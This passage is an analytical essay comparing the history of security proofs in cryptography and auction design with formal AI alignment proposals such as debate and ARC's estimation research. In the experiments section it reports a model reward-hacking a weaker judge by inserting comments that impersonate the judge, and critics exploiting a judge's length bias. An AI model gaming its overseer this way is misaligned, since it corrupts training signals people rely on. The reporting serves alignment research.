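By 1991, theorists had defined security against an adversary who can have other messages decrypted, but *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* confirms that people generally viewed active adversaries as a theoretical issue. No sensible server would hand out full decryptions, but Bleichenbacher's attack needed only one bit per message, which servers revealed automatically. Researchers had already proved that predicting a single bit of an RSA message is as hard as recovering the whole message. Designers could take that as reassurance, but it also means that a device that reliably reveals one bit can be used to recover the whole message.

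One SSL program that Bleichenbacher examined could have made his attack impractical by always checking a version number inside the decrypted message. It checked the number only in a compatibility mode, because the number was meant to stop a different attack. According to the notice reproduced in *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), web servers were exposed, while secure email was either not susceptible or already protected. Vendors issued patches that hid the error, and the standard's next version introduced a new format. But the old format remained in use, and in 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found variants of the same weakness on 27 of the 100 most visited web domains, including Facebook's.

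In this case, it is unusually clear that following the theory would have prevented the attack. A scheme that meets the 1991 definition is secure against an adversary who gets complete decryptions, so it is also secure against one who gets only error messages about them. But the schemes that provably met the definition in 1991 were far too slow for a web server, so engineers had no practical way to meet it until a few years later.

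### A flawed proof and an unrelated attack

The new format was OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published in 1994 with a proof in the random oracle model. The sender adds zeros to the message and picks a random number. She hashes the random number and uses the result to scramble the padded message, which gives a first block. She then hashes the first block and uses that to scramble the random number, which gives a second block, and encrypts both blocks together with RSA. The receiver undoes these steps and rejects the result if the zeros do not reappear. This was meant to ensure that only someone who already knew a message could produce a valid encryption of it, so an attacker would learn nothing from having it decrypted.

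Cryptographers took OAEP's security proof to cover attackers who request decryptions after seeing the encrypted message they want to read. In 2001 Victor Shoup pointed out that it covered only requests made beforehand, when the attacker does not yet have that encryption to work from. Suppose OAEP were used with an encryption function that left the first block visible and let people flip chosen bits of the hidden second block. An attacker could flip one bit of the message in the first block, hash the old and new versions of that block to see how the second block should change, and make that change. The zeros that the receiver checks would be unchanged, so the receiver would decrypt the result to the target message with one bit flipped. Shoup showed that such a function could still be hard to reverse, so assuming only that the function is hard to reverse was not enough to prove OAEP secure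 in general.

RSA does not leave the first block visible. Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in the same year that anyone who could recover the first block from an RSA encryption could recover everything, so the theorem still held for RSA, the case people used. The new reduction has to run the attacker twice, so its chance of success is roughly the square of the attacker's. If the attacker succeeds one time in a million, the reduction solves the RSA problem about one time in a trillion.

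James Manger presented a real attack on OAEP at the conference where both of those papers appeared. The standard required the decrypted number to begin with a zero byte. An attacker who could tell whether a server's rejection came from this check or a later one could decrypt a message encrypted under a 1,024-bit key with about a thousand queries. A careless implementation of OAEP was therefore much easier to attack than the format OAEP replaced. Koblitz and Menezes note that even if the error messages were identical, the time the server took to reject a message could reveal which check had failed.

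For seven years cryptographers misunderstood what the OAEP proof covered, but as far as anyone knows this exposed no user's messages. The practical attack used information that the server would not reveal under the proof's assumptions. Shoup's discovery and the repair are good evidence that theorists can find mistakes in an important proof, but they don't tell us much about what engineers would have built without one. Engineers might have found a format as good as OAEP by trial and error, though their previous attempt had failed.

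### Errors and delays that the models left out

SSL and its successor, TLS, faced a longer series of such attacks on the encryption of ordinary traffic. The sender attached an authentication tag to each message, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted everything. The receiver decrypted the message, checked the padding, and then checked the tag. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved a version of this method secure, but his model left out the padding.

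Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues used the padding to read messages. An attacker can change the last byte of a decrypted block in a controlled way by altering the encrypted block before it. She tries all 256 changes. Nearly all fail the padding check, but one produces valid padding and fails later, at the tag check. If she can time the rejections, she can tell which change produced valid padding and deduce the original byte.

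TLS 1.1 was meant to stop this in 2006 by making the receiver check the tag even when the padding was wrong. A timing difference remained, but the designers thought it was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved the method secure, but warned that their proof assumed an attacker could not tell why decryption had failed. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining timing difference.

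Koblitz and Menezes present this as a cycle in which theorists prove a simplified protocol secure, attackers exploit what they left out, and the theorists revise the model. The chronology supports them, and Krawczyk had assured users that current implementations were safe. But in the same paper he also proved that encrypting first and tagging the encrypted message is secure with any good cipher and tag, while the order SSL used is not secure in general. With the safer order, a receiver would have rejected altered messages before looking at the padding. Engineers kept the old order partly because changing it would have broken compatibility with existing software. Krawczyk's paper therefore contained both a misleading assurance and the advice that would have prevented the attacks. Paterson co-wrote both the 2011 proof and the 2013 attack, although the critics' account can make provers and attackers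 sound like separate groups.

Bluetooth is a simpler example of a proof about the wrong protocol. Two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, and the owner checks that both display the same six-digit number. In the proof Yehuda Lindell published for this method in 2009, the six digits depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices they depended only on the x coordinates. Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found in 2018 that an attacker could replace both y coordinates with zero without changing the displayed number. Each device then had an even chance of computing a key of zero, so a quarter of the time they agreed on a key the attacker knew. Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations, at a time when the number of Bluetooth devices shipped each year equalled about half the world's population.

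Lindell's theorem was true of the protocol he analysed. An engineer could have prevented the attack by including the y coordinate or by checking that each received point was on the curve. A proof that used the actual coordinates would have drawn attention to the need for one of these steps.

### TLS 1.3

The group that wrote TLS 1.3 instead published 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018 and invited researchers to attack them, partly through a 2016 workshop held for that purpose. Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe described this as a change from patching a protocol after release to breaking and fixing it beforehand.

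Theorists directly influenced the design of TLS 1.3. Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee proposed a method of agreeing on keys that became the basis for the protocol's own, and several teams proved properties of successive drafts. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe used a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. They found that a planned extension, which would let clients identify themselves later in a connection, allowed an attacker to impersonate a client to a server. The TLS working group changed the design before anyone depended on it.

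The final version also removed many of the features that earlier attacks had exploited. Browsers no longer send a secret encrypted with RSA, so Bleichenbacher's attack has nothing to decrypt. Methods that encrypt and authenticate together replaced the old combination of tags and padding.

The analyses still missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. When two computers share a key in advance and each can act as either client or server, an attacker can reflect one computer's messages back to it. That computer then completes a connection with itself without detecting that it hasn't reached the other. The relevant proofs had assumed that a computer using a given key always played the same role.

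The impersonation flaw is the best evidence that theory improved TLS 1.3, because researchers found it in a draft and the designers removed it. The protocol's overall record is harder to interpret because its designers also had twenty years of known attacks to learn from, and experienced engineers might have removed RSA and the old padding for that reason alone.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

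All of these proofs depend on some mathematical problem being hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Three days later, Tangermann (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the weakness concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which many web connections use to agree on keys.

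If somebody finds an easier way to solve the problem underlying a proof by reduction, the theorem remains true but may no longer give users a reason to feel safe. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a reduction was wrong or that a definition of security was badly chosen. Until the companies release details, outsiders can't tell which reductions are affected or how much easier the problem has become.

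The announcement does weaken the argument, which Goldreich, Koblitz and Menezes all accept, that cryptographers should rely on simple, widely studied assumptions. If the press report is right, mathematicians studied this problem for about forty years without finding what AI models helped to find in months. Long study by humans may be much weaker evidence of hardness than either side supposed.

For now, cryptographers have few alternatives to testing systems by trying to break them. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise bases confidence in these systems on their withstanding rigorous scrutiny, and sees no sign that the field's foundations are failing. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) Diffie and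 Hellman hoped that proof would replace this kind of testing. It has not, but it has narrowed what must be tested to a few mathematical problems.

Separate results that Anthropic published in November, including a quantum attack on structured lattices, show how an assumption can weaken without any practical break. Structured lattices are the mathematical objects behind several of the new standards. The attack shows that as the standards' underlying problem grows in one particular way, its difficulty rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Yet CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the sizes people use, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough. The attack exploits algebraic structure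 that designers had included for efficiency, as Shamir's attack on knapsack codes did, and lattices without that structure are unaffected. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards and designing systems so that a weakened scheme can be replaced quickly.

Good definitions make such replacement easier. If designers have proved a protocol secure with any key exchange that meets a stated definition, they can substitute another that meets it and keep the rest of the proof. The NSA had already called for a faster transition on 2 December. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that the ability to replace algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

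AI may also make proofs easier to check, but someone still has to choose what to prove. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) observes that anyone can verify an attack like this by running it, whereas a subtler improvement may need a machine-checked proof, and experts must then confirm that the theorem states the intended claim. Popek's formula for a secure operating system would have passed a proof checker easily, because every function satisfied it.

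### Auctions for search advertising

Google also acted before theorists had analysed what it was doing. The search company GoTo.com charged advertisers whatever they bid and let them change their bids at any time. Two rivals for the top position would therefore outbid each other by a cent until one gave up and dropped to a much lower bid. The other then dropped to just above that bid, and the two started outbidding each other again.

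In 2002 Google introduced what economists now call the generalized second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. Google also adjusted for how often people clicked on each advertisement. A winner no longer had to keep lowering her bid to avoid overpaying, because the auction lowered her price automatically.

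Google's ad auction looks like Vickrey's, and Google credited Nobel Prize-winning economics in its publicity. But Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed in 2007 that honest bidding is not always best in this auction. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 90, and a click is worth $10 to Ann, $8 to Ben and $3 to Cleo. If all three bid honestly, Ann pays $8 a click for the top position and gains $200 a day. If she bids $7 instead, she gets the second position at $3 a click and gains $630 a day.

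Edelman and his colleagues, and independently Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, worked out what bidders might do instead. In this example, Ann can bid $10, Ben $3.50 and Cleo $3. Ann now gains $650 in the top position, so she has no reason to move down. Ben gains $450 in the second position and would have to pay $10 a click to take the top one. Cleo would have to pay more than a click is worth to her. In total, Ann pays $350 and Ben pays $270, the same as in a VCG auction. The economists proved that an equilibrium like this always exists in their model, and that any other equilibrium of the same stable kind raises at least as much money.

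This explains why Google's auction could work well even though it isn't truthful. The explanation can't have caused Google's success, because the company was already earning billions of dollars a year from the auction. Varian later recalled that Google had considered switching to VCG in 2002 but was too busy with its growing business. He said the company also worried that advertisers would find VCG hard to understand and would have to get used to raising their bids. A decade later, Google adopted VCG for ads on other companies' websites.

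Theory did lead practice in setting minimum prices. In 2008 Ostrovsky and Schwarz used Myerson's theory of optimal auctions to set new minimums for more than 450,000 search terms at Yahoo, leaving a random sample at the old minimum of 10 cents. Revenue from the terms with new prices rose relative to the rest. This is the only case here with a randomized control group, so we can tell what would have happened without the new prices. But the control was a flat 10 cents, and an experienced manager who raised prices by guesswork might have captured some of the gain.

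Display advertising, such as banners on news sites, is another part of the market, and it has since moved away from truthful auctions. In 2019 Google switched its main exchange for these ads from a second-price to a first-price auction. By then publishers were often running several auctions in succession for the same space, and bidding honestly is not always the best strategy across a series of auctions, even if it is best in each one alone. A second-price rule also requires bidders to trust the auctioneer, who can raise the price by inventing a bid just below the highest one.

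### Buying back television channels

In 2012 the US Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to buy channels from television stations and sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. Stations that didn't sell would stay on the air but might have to move to another channel, so that the frequencies for sale formed a continuous block. The FCC hired a team of advisers led by the economist Paul Milgrom. The team included Ilya Segal, who had spoken at the 2001 workshop on mechanism design, and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown.

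The FCC offered each station a high price and lowered it round by round. A station could leave the auction at any time and keep broadcasting. Before the FCC lowered a station's price, a computer checked whether that station would still fit into the remaining channels alongside all those that had left. If not, the price stopped falling and the FCC bought the station.

Suppose two neighbouring stations would interfere with each other if they shared a channel, and only one channel is left. One owner would sell for at least $20 million and the other for at least $30 million. The offers to both start at $100 million and fall together. Just below $30 million, the second owner leaves the auction and takes the channel, so the first sells for about $30 million. Neither could have gained by leaving earlier or later. As in the auctions of Lehmann and colleagues, a winner's price depends on the point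 at which it would have stopped winning. Owners only have to decide whether the current offer is good enough.

VCG would have been much harder to run, because each payment is the difference between two very large totals. If the totals are around $10 billion and the computer finds them only to within 1%, a payment could be wrong by $100 million, which may be more than the station is worth.

Checking whether a station would fit is a version of colouring a map so that no two neighbours share a colour, a problem that is NP-complete in general. The auction involved about 3,000 American and Canadian stations and 2.7 million restrictions on which could use which channels. But Leyton-Brown and his students knew where the stations were and could practise on simulated auctions. Their program, SATFC, ran eight search methods in parallel, which another program had tuned to work well together on these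 problems. When SATFC ran out of time, the auction treated the station as impossible to fit and froze its price, so every failure risked making the government overpay. In simulations by members of the design team, weaker solvers led to more expensive results.

The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz. Stations wanted $86.4 billion for it and phone companies offered about $23 billion, so the FCC reduced its target three times. By the time the auction ended in March 2017, the FCC had cleared 84 megahertz and sold 70 of them for $19.8 billion. It paid 175 stations $10.05 billion, and more than $7 billion went towards reducing the federal deficit.

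Theory clearly led here, since nobody had run an auction like this before and the design came from research on clock auctions and approximate algorithms. It is harder to say whether the result was good, because nobody observes what a station is worth to its owner and the FCC can't repeat the auction under other rules. The simulations help in judging the choice of solver, but they use assumed values and come from people who helped build the system.

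The argument for honest bidding also assumes that each owner has one station. In the example, somebody who owned both could keep the second out of the auction. No channel would then be left for the first, and its price would freeze at $100 million. Private equity firms had bought many stations before the auction, and Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues later estimated that owners of several stations could have raised the FCC's costs by withholding some of them.

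### Whose interests auction designers serve

When Milgrom and Robert Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics, the prize committee said they had invented a new kind of auction "on behalf of a seller motivated by broad societal benefit". In *Why this year's Nobel Prize marks a revolution in economic thought*, the historians of economics Nik-Khah and Mirowski (2020) reply that in the first big spectrum auctions, in the 1990s, the two men worked for Pacific Bell, a telephone company that intended to bid. They argue that economists who once advised governments on the public good had begun to sell custom-made markets to clients. They also blame the FCC's use of the Milgrom-Wilson auction for shell companies, lawsuits, bankruptcies and industry consolidation, and suggest that the 2017 auction may have given private equity firms an exorbitant share. They don't think game theory can settle whose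 interests a market should serve, because that is a political question.

Defenders can answer some of these criticisms. Rival companies also hired economists, and the FCC had its own staff and its own adviser, John McMillan, to judge the proposals. Pacific Bell therefore could not just impose the rules it preferred. The most notorious bankruptcies followed an auction in which the FCC let small firms pay in instalments. That credit policy was separate from the bidding format. In 2016, Milgrom's team was working for the FCC itself.

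These answers don't refute the political point. A proof that an auction is truthful or efficient takes the auction's objective as given, and the FCC's advisers could not derive from theory how much broadcasters should earn from giving up public airwaves. Nik-Khah and Mirowski's argument about consequences is weaker, because they don't compare the FCC's auctions with spectrum sales under other rules or with the lotteries the FCC used before. Companies might have merged and gone to court whichever method the FCC chose.

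### Implications for the two views

Cryptographic definitions were more useful in practice than the number of broken protocols suggests. Theorists had described chosen-ciphertext attacks before Bleichenbacher carried one out on SSL, and had identified a safer order for encrypting and authenticating messages before anyone exploited the way messages were padded. Better use of existing theory would have prevented both failures. But no definition then in use would have led an engineer to measure how long a server took to reject a message. People found such leaks by examining real systems, often with the definitions in mind. Bleichenbacher, for example, recognised that an error message gave an attacker a small part of the decryption access that theorists had assumed for their adversary.

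That favours doing the two kinds of work together, as the TLS 1.3 group did, over doing one first and the other later. It also suggests that Koblitz and Menezes are right to want proofs compared line by line with the deployed protocol, since a mismatch in a single coordinate left Bluetooth users unprotected despite the proof.

Search companies could work out their auction rules in practice because they saw their revenue every day and could change a rule for some search terms while leaving others alone. The FCC had to experiment in simulation because it was going to run its auction only once, with thousands of stations and billions of dollars at stake.

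## Formal models of alignment so far

Theorists have proposed several formal models of alignment since 2018, and the histories of cryptography and mechanism design suggest four questions to ask about each. Does the model rely on worst-case hardness when typical cases matter, as the knapsack codes did? Does one of its assumptions hide the hard part of the problem? Are definitions that people reached in different ways equivalent, as the three definitions of secure encryption were? And could an experiment show the model is wrong?

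### Debate as a tree of claims

Debate is the most developed of these models. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei took the mathematics of interactive proofs and added a second prover who wants the first to lose. Chess shows why an opponent helps. A spectator who can't analyse a position can still find out whether White has a forced win by watching two perfect players finish the game. The spectator follows only one line of play instead of checking every possible reply. They proved that if both debaters are perfect, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, which is as much as interactive proofs achieve.

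The same approach works for a tree of claims. Suppose Alice says eight receipts total $370. Bob thinks she is wrong, and the judge has time to look at only one receipt. Alice has to split her claim in two, so she says the first four receipts total $100 and the last four total $270. Bob disputes the $270. She says receipts 5 and 6 total $110 and receipts 7 and 8 total $160, and he disputes the $160. She then says receipt 7 is for $70 and receipt 8 is for $90. Bob disputes receipt 8, the judge finds that it is for $80, and Alice loses. At each step, at least one of her two smaller claims had to be false, because if both were true, the larger claim would be true too. With a million receipts, Bob would need about 20 steps, and the judge would still look at only one receipt.

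*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate's transcript the judge has to read. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, there is a debate that the judge can decide after reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This limit covers only the amount of reading, and the question left for the judge at the end may still be hard.

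### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which half of the receipts Alice got wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that had come up in experiments and can occur when debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so that everyone knows the argument has a flaw but nobody can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

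Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she can split this into claims that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 62, and none from 63 to 92. The last claim is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97, and Bob can discover this by trying every number. But if Alice's number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, he can't. Both debaters can still use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's claims is false but has to guess which, and he has to guess again each time she splits a range.

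In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras require that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. They treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers any question in a single step. Ideally, the judge consults the oracle only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. To avoid obfuscation, the honest debater writes out its whole argument, in steps that a person could check, before hearing any objection. Its opponent can then only point to a step.

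*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by Brown-Cohen, explains why this is often impractical. An AI system may reach its answer through a short argument that only another AI system could follow, while the version people could check is too long to write out. Debaters would then have to go back to splitting claims and exploring one path.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but changed the opponent's task. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely they are to be true, rather than find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover is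 rewarded if the estimator's later answers or the final judgment show that the prover was right, and the reward is larger if the estimate was further off.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore no longer gains much by confusing the estimator.

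The main theorem shows that a prover can secure a minimum payoff against any estimator by answering honestly, provided that it knows the answer to every subclaim and can split the problem in a stable way. It also shows that, for any given prover, some estimator holds the prover's average payoff to roughly that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time would therefore earn only about 60% of the minimum that honesty would have secured. If training leads to the right kind of equilibrium, the prover's answers will nearly always be correct.

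Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how unstable the argument is. Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to change the result, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. For a mathematical proof with 99 steps, any of which could ruin it, ρ is 99. A prover with only unstable arguments will lose even when they are correct. The estimator's half of the theorem doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument may cause the protocol to reject a true claim but not to reward a false one.

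The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so going from five subclaims to ten multiplies this factor by 65,536. A more serious difficulty is that the proof uses the true answers at every step of constructing the estimator, and finding those could take exponential time. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it. UK AISI suspects that no faster construction exists in general, and lists proving this as an open problem.

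The original version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and fixed it with a different definition. The corrected paper, which lists them as co-authors, is dated July 2026, 13 months after the original. Cryptographers took seven years to notice that the proof of the OAEP encryption format covered less than they thought, and as with this theorem, the main idea survived.

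*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One debater splits a claim into subclaims and declares which are true. The other can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one. Suppose the first debater declares that 66 of 99 studies support a claim, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 declarations are then false, so a random pick among them has about a one in four chance of being false. If claims have to be split five times, about 4^5, or 1,024, debates should be enough to catch the lie once on average. Checking everything would mean checking 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion.

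In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, as in a truthful mechanism. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better.

Stability turned out to be equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity theorists had already defined while studying how many questions it takes to check an untrusted proof. The early definitions of secure encryption also turned out to be equivalent to each other, and this kind of agreement suggests that stability is a natural idea. But those encryption definitions all left out adversaries who could have messages decrypted, and the debate protocols all assume that human judgment is a reliable oracle. UK AISI's list of open problems includes human judges who make systematic mistakes, and debaters that hold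 back their best answers so that training won't reinforce those answers.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theorists analysed how debaters play but not how they learn. In their model, the debaters have to discover what convinces the judge from one verdict at a time. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. Misjudged debates also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning, where 100 wrong labels need not add many more than 100 mistakes over a long run. In debate, the number of added mistakes can be any fixed multiple of the number of misjudged debates, depending on the problem.

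Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will ever solve the hardest problems in the class that the 2018 theorem covers, because no physical computer is likely to. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a problem that is hard in the worst case, but it has probably learned regularities in natural proteins. If they are right, the 2018 theorem has the same fault as the knapsack codes, since it concerns worst cases that may never come up. The later protocols are less open to this objection, because they compare the debaters' computing power only with each other's. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and extends single-prover interactive proofs to computations that consult an oracle.

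### Experiments with language models

Debate also makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. Google DeepMind tested it as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. When the model was rewarded simply for convincing the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy began to fall. It had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such comments.

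In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

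The critic needed a word limit, though. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A limit of up to 150 words worked, but it also keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its own answer and nobody replies. For three of the five pairs of debater and judge, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic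 was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. In one of these two pairs, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with a theory whose power comes from many rounds, although the judges could see the whole problem and answer from the start. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal did help when they weakened their judge.

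*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people as judges. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners, before and after reading arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. That is a real improvement for people who often started from a misconception, but guessing would have got 50%. Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

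None of these experiments used the recursive protocols from the theorems, so nobody has yet tested whether training finds a good estimator or whether real arguments are stable. The experiments did show that some judges have habits debaters can exploit. Theorists leave out such habits when they model judgment as an oracle.

### Estimating what a network will do

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than arguments about its answers. If a system does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, ten million tests have only about a 1% chance of catching it. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the weights, without first having to observe a failure.

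One approach uses heuristic arguments, which treat things as independent until somebody points out a connection. Of the 900 three-digit numbers, about a seventh are divisible by 7 and an eleventh by 11, so about 900/77, or 11.7, should be divisible by both. The true number is 11. The same reasoning for 4 and 6 gives 37.5, but the true number is 75, because 4 and 6 share a factor of 2. A good method would start from 37.5 and allow the estimate to be corrected when someone pointed out the shared factor. Theorists hope to make such arguments precise enough for a computer to check, even though they aren't proofs.

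This approach works only if striking patterns have reasons that somebody can state. Suppose a network turns 20 input bits into ten numbers, and a catastrophe corresponds to all ten being negative. If the weights are random and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, about one input in 1,024 should cause a catastrophe, or roughly 1,000 of the million or so possible inputs. If none does, either this is an enormous coincidence or the network has some structure that prevents catastrophes.

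The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that when a network has no catastrophic input, there is always a short explanation why. More precisely, there should be an efficient checker that accepts some explanation for every such network, and rejects every proposed explanation for, say, 99% of random networks. Aaronson is sceptical, and thinks that when a network has such a property, the reason may usually be inscrutable.

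Christiano originally posed the question for random circuits of reversible logic gates, because many random neural networks give nearly the same output for every input, and the question makes little sense for those networks. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out which networks avoid this problem. Each neuron in a network applies a fixed "activation function" to the weighted sum of its inputs. They proved that, in random networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over a standard bell curve. Any function that takes opposite values at x and −x meets this condition. A function that is sometimes positive and never negative fails it, because its positive average adds the same component to the neurons' outputs for every input, so different inputs start to look alike.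 The theorem makes the question meaningful for neural networks but does not answer it.

The conjecture covers every network with no catastrophic input, including one whose designer has hidden its structure. Cryptographers are good at hiding structure, so they might find a counterexample. But such a counterexample might have as little bearing on trained networks as the artificial schemes of Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi had on ordinary signatures.

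*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a goal that is easier to test. According to the matching sampling principle, for any network design and any level of precision, some method that works from the weights can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as efficiently as trying random inputs. The method only has to do this on average over random networks. For a single neuron that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, with x drawn from a standard bell curve, calculus directly gives the average output, about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 random values of x to bring the typical error down to 0.001. Whole networks are much harder because each layer feeds the next, but ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one standard kind of wide random network.

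Nobody deploys a random network, however, and an average-case result is useful only if the average is over networks like the ones people deploy. Merkle and Hellman's lists were easier to solve than random knapsacks because they had hidden structure, and training also gives networks structure. ARC hopes to detect this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. Winer lists this among the things ARC needs, along with a way to handle realistic inputs and a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. Defining that function would require solving much of the original problem of saying what people want.

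ARC also lacks a clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the methods the principle allows. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Researchers can compare the running time of a particular estimator with that of sampling, but they can't prove the general principle false until ARC settles the definition.

### Conflicting preferences and competing systems

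Social choice, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, offers models of how to handle people's disagreements about which outcomes are good. AI companies commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, by fitting a score to each answer so that higher-scoring answers are more likely to win. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if every rater compares every pair, B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six, so the usual scoring method puts B first. Without C, which is nobody's favourite, the same method would put A first.

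Both outcomes are defensible, since A is the majority's choice and B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that an option like C should not affect the order of A and B. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved, roughly, that any voting rule that can elect any of three or more options sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences, unless it lets one person decide everything. Definitions of a fair compromise therefore don't converge as definitions of secrecy did. Theorists can show what each rule does, but choosing between rules is a political question, as Nik-Khah and Mirowski argued about auctions.

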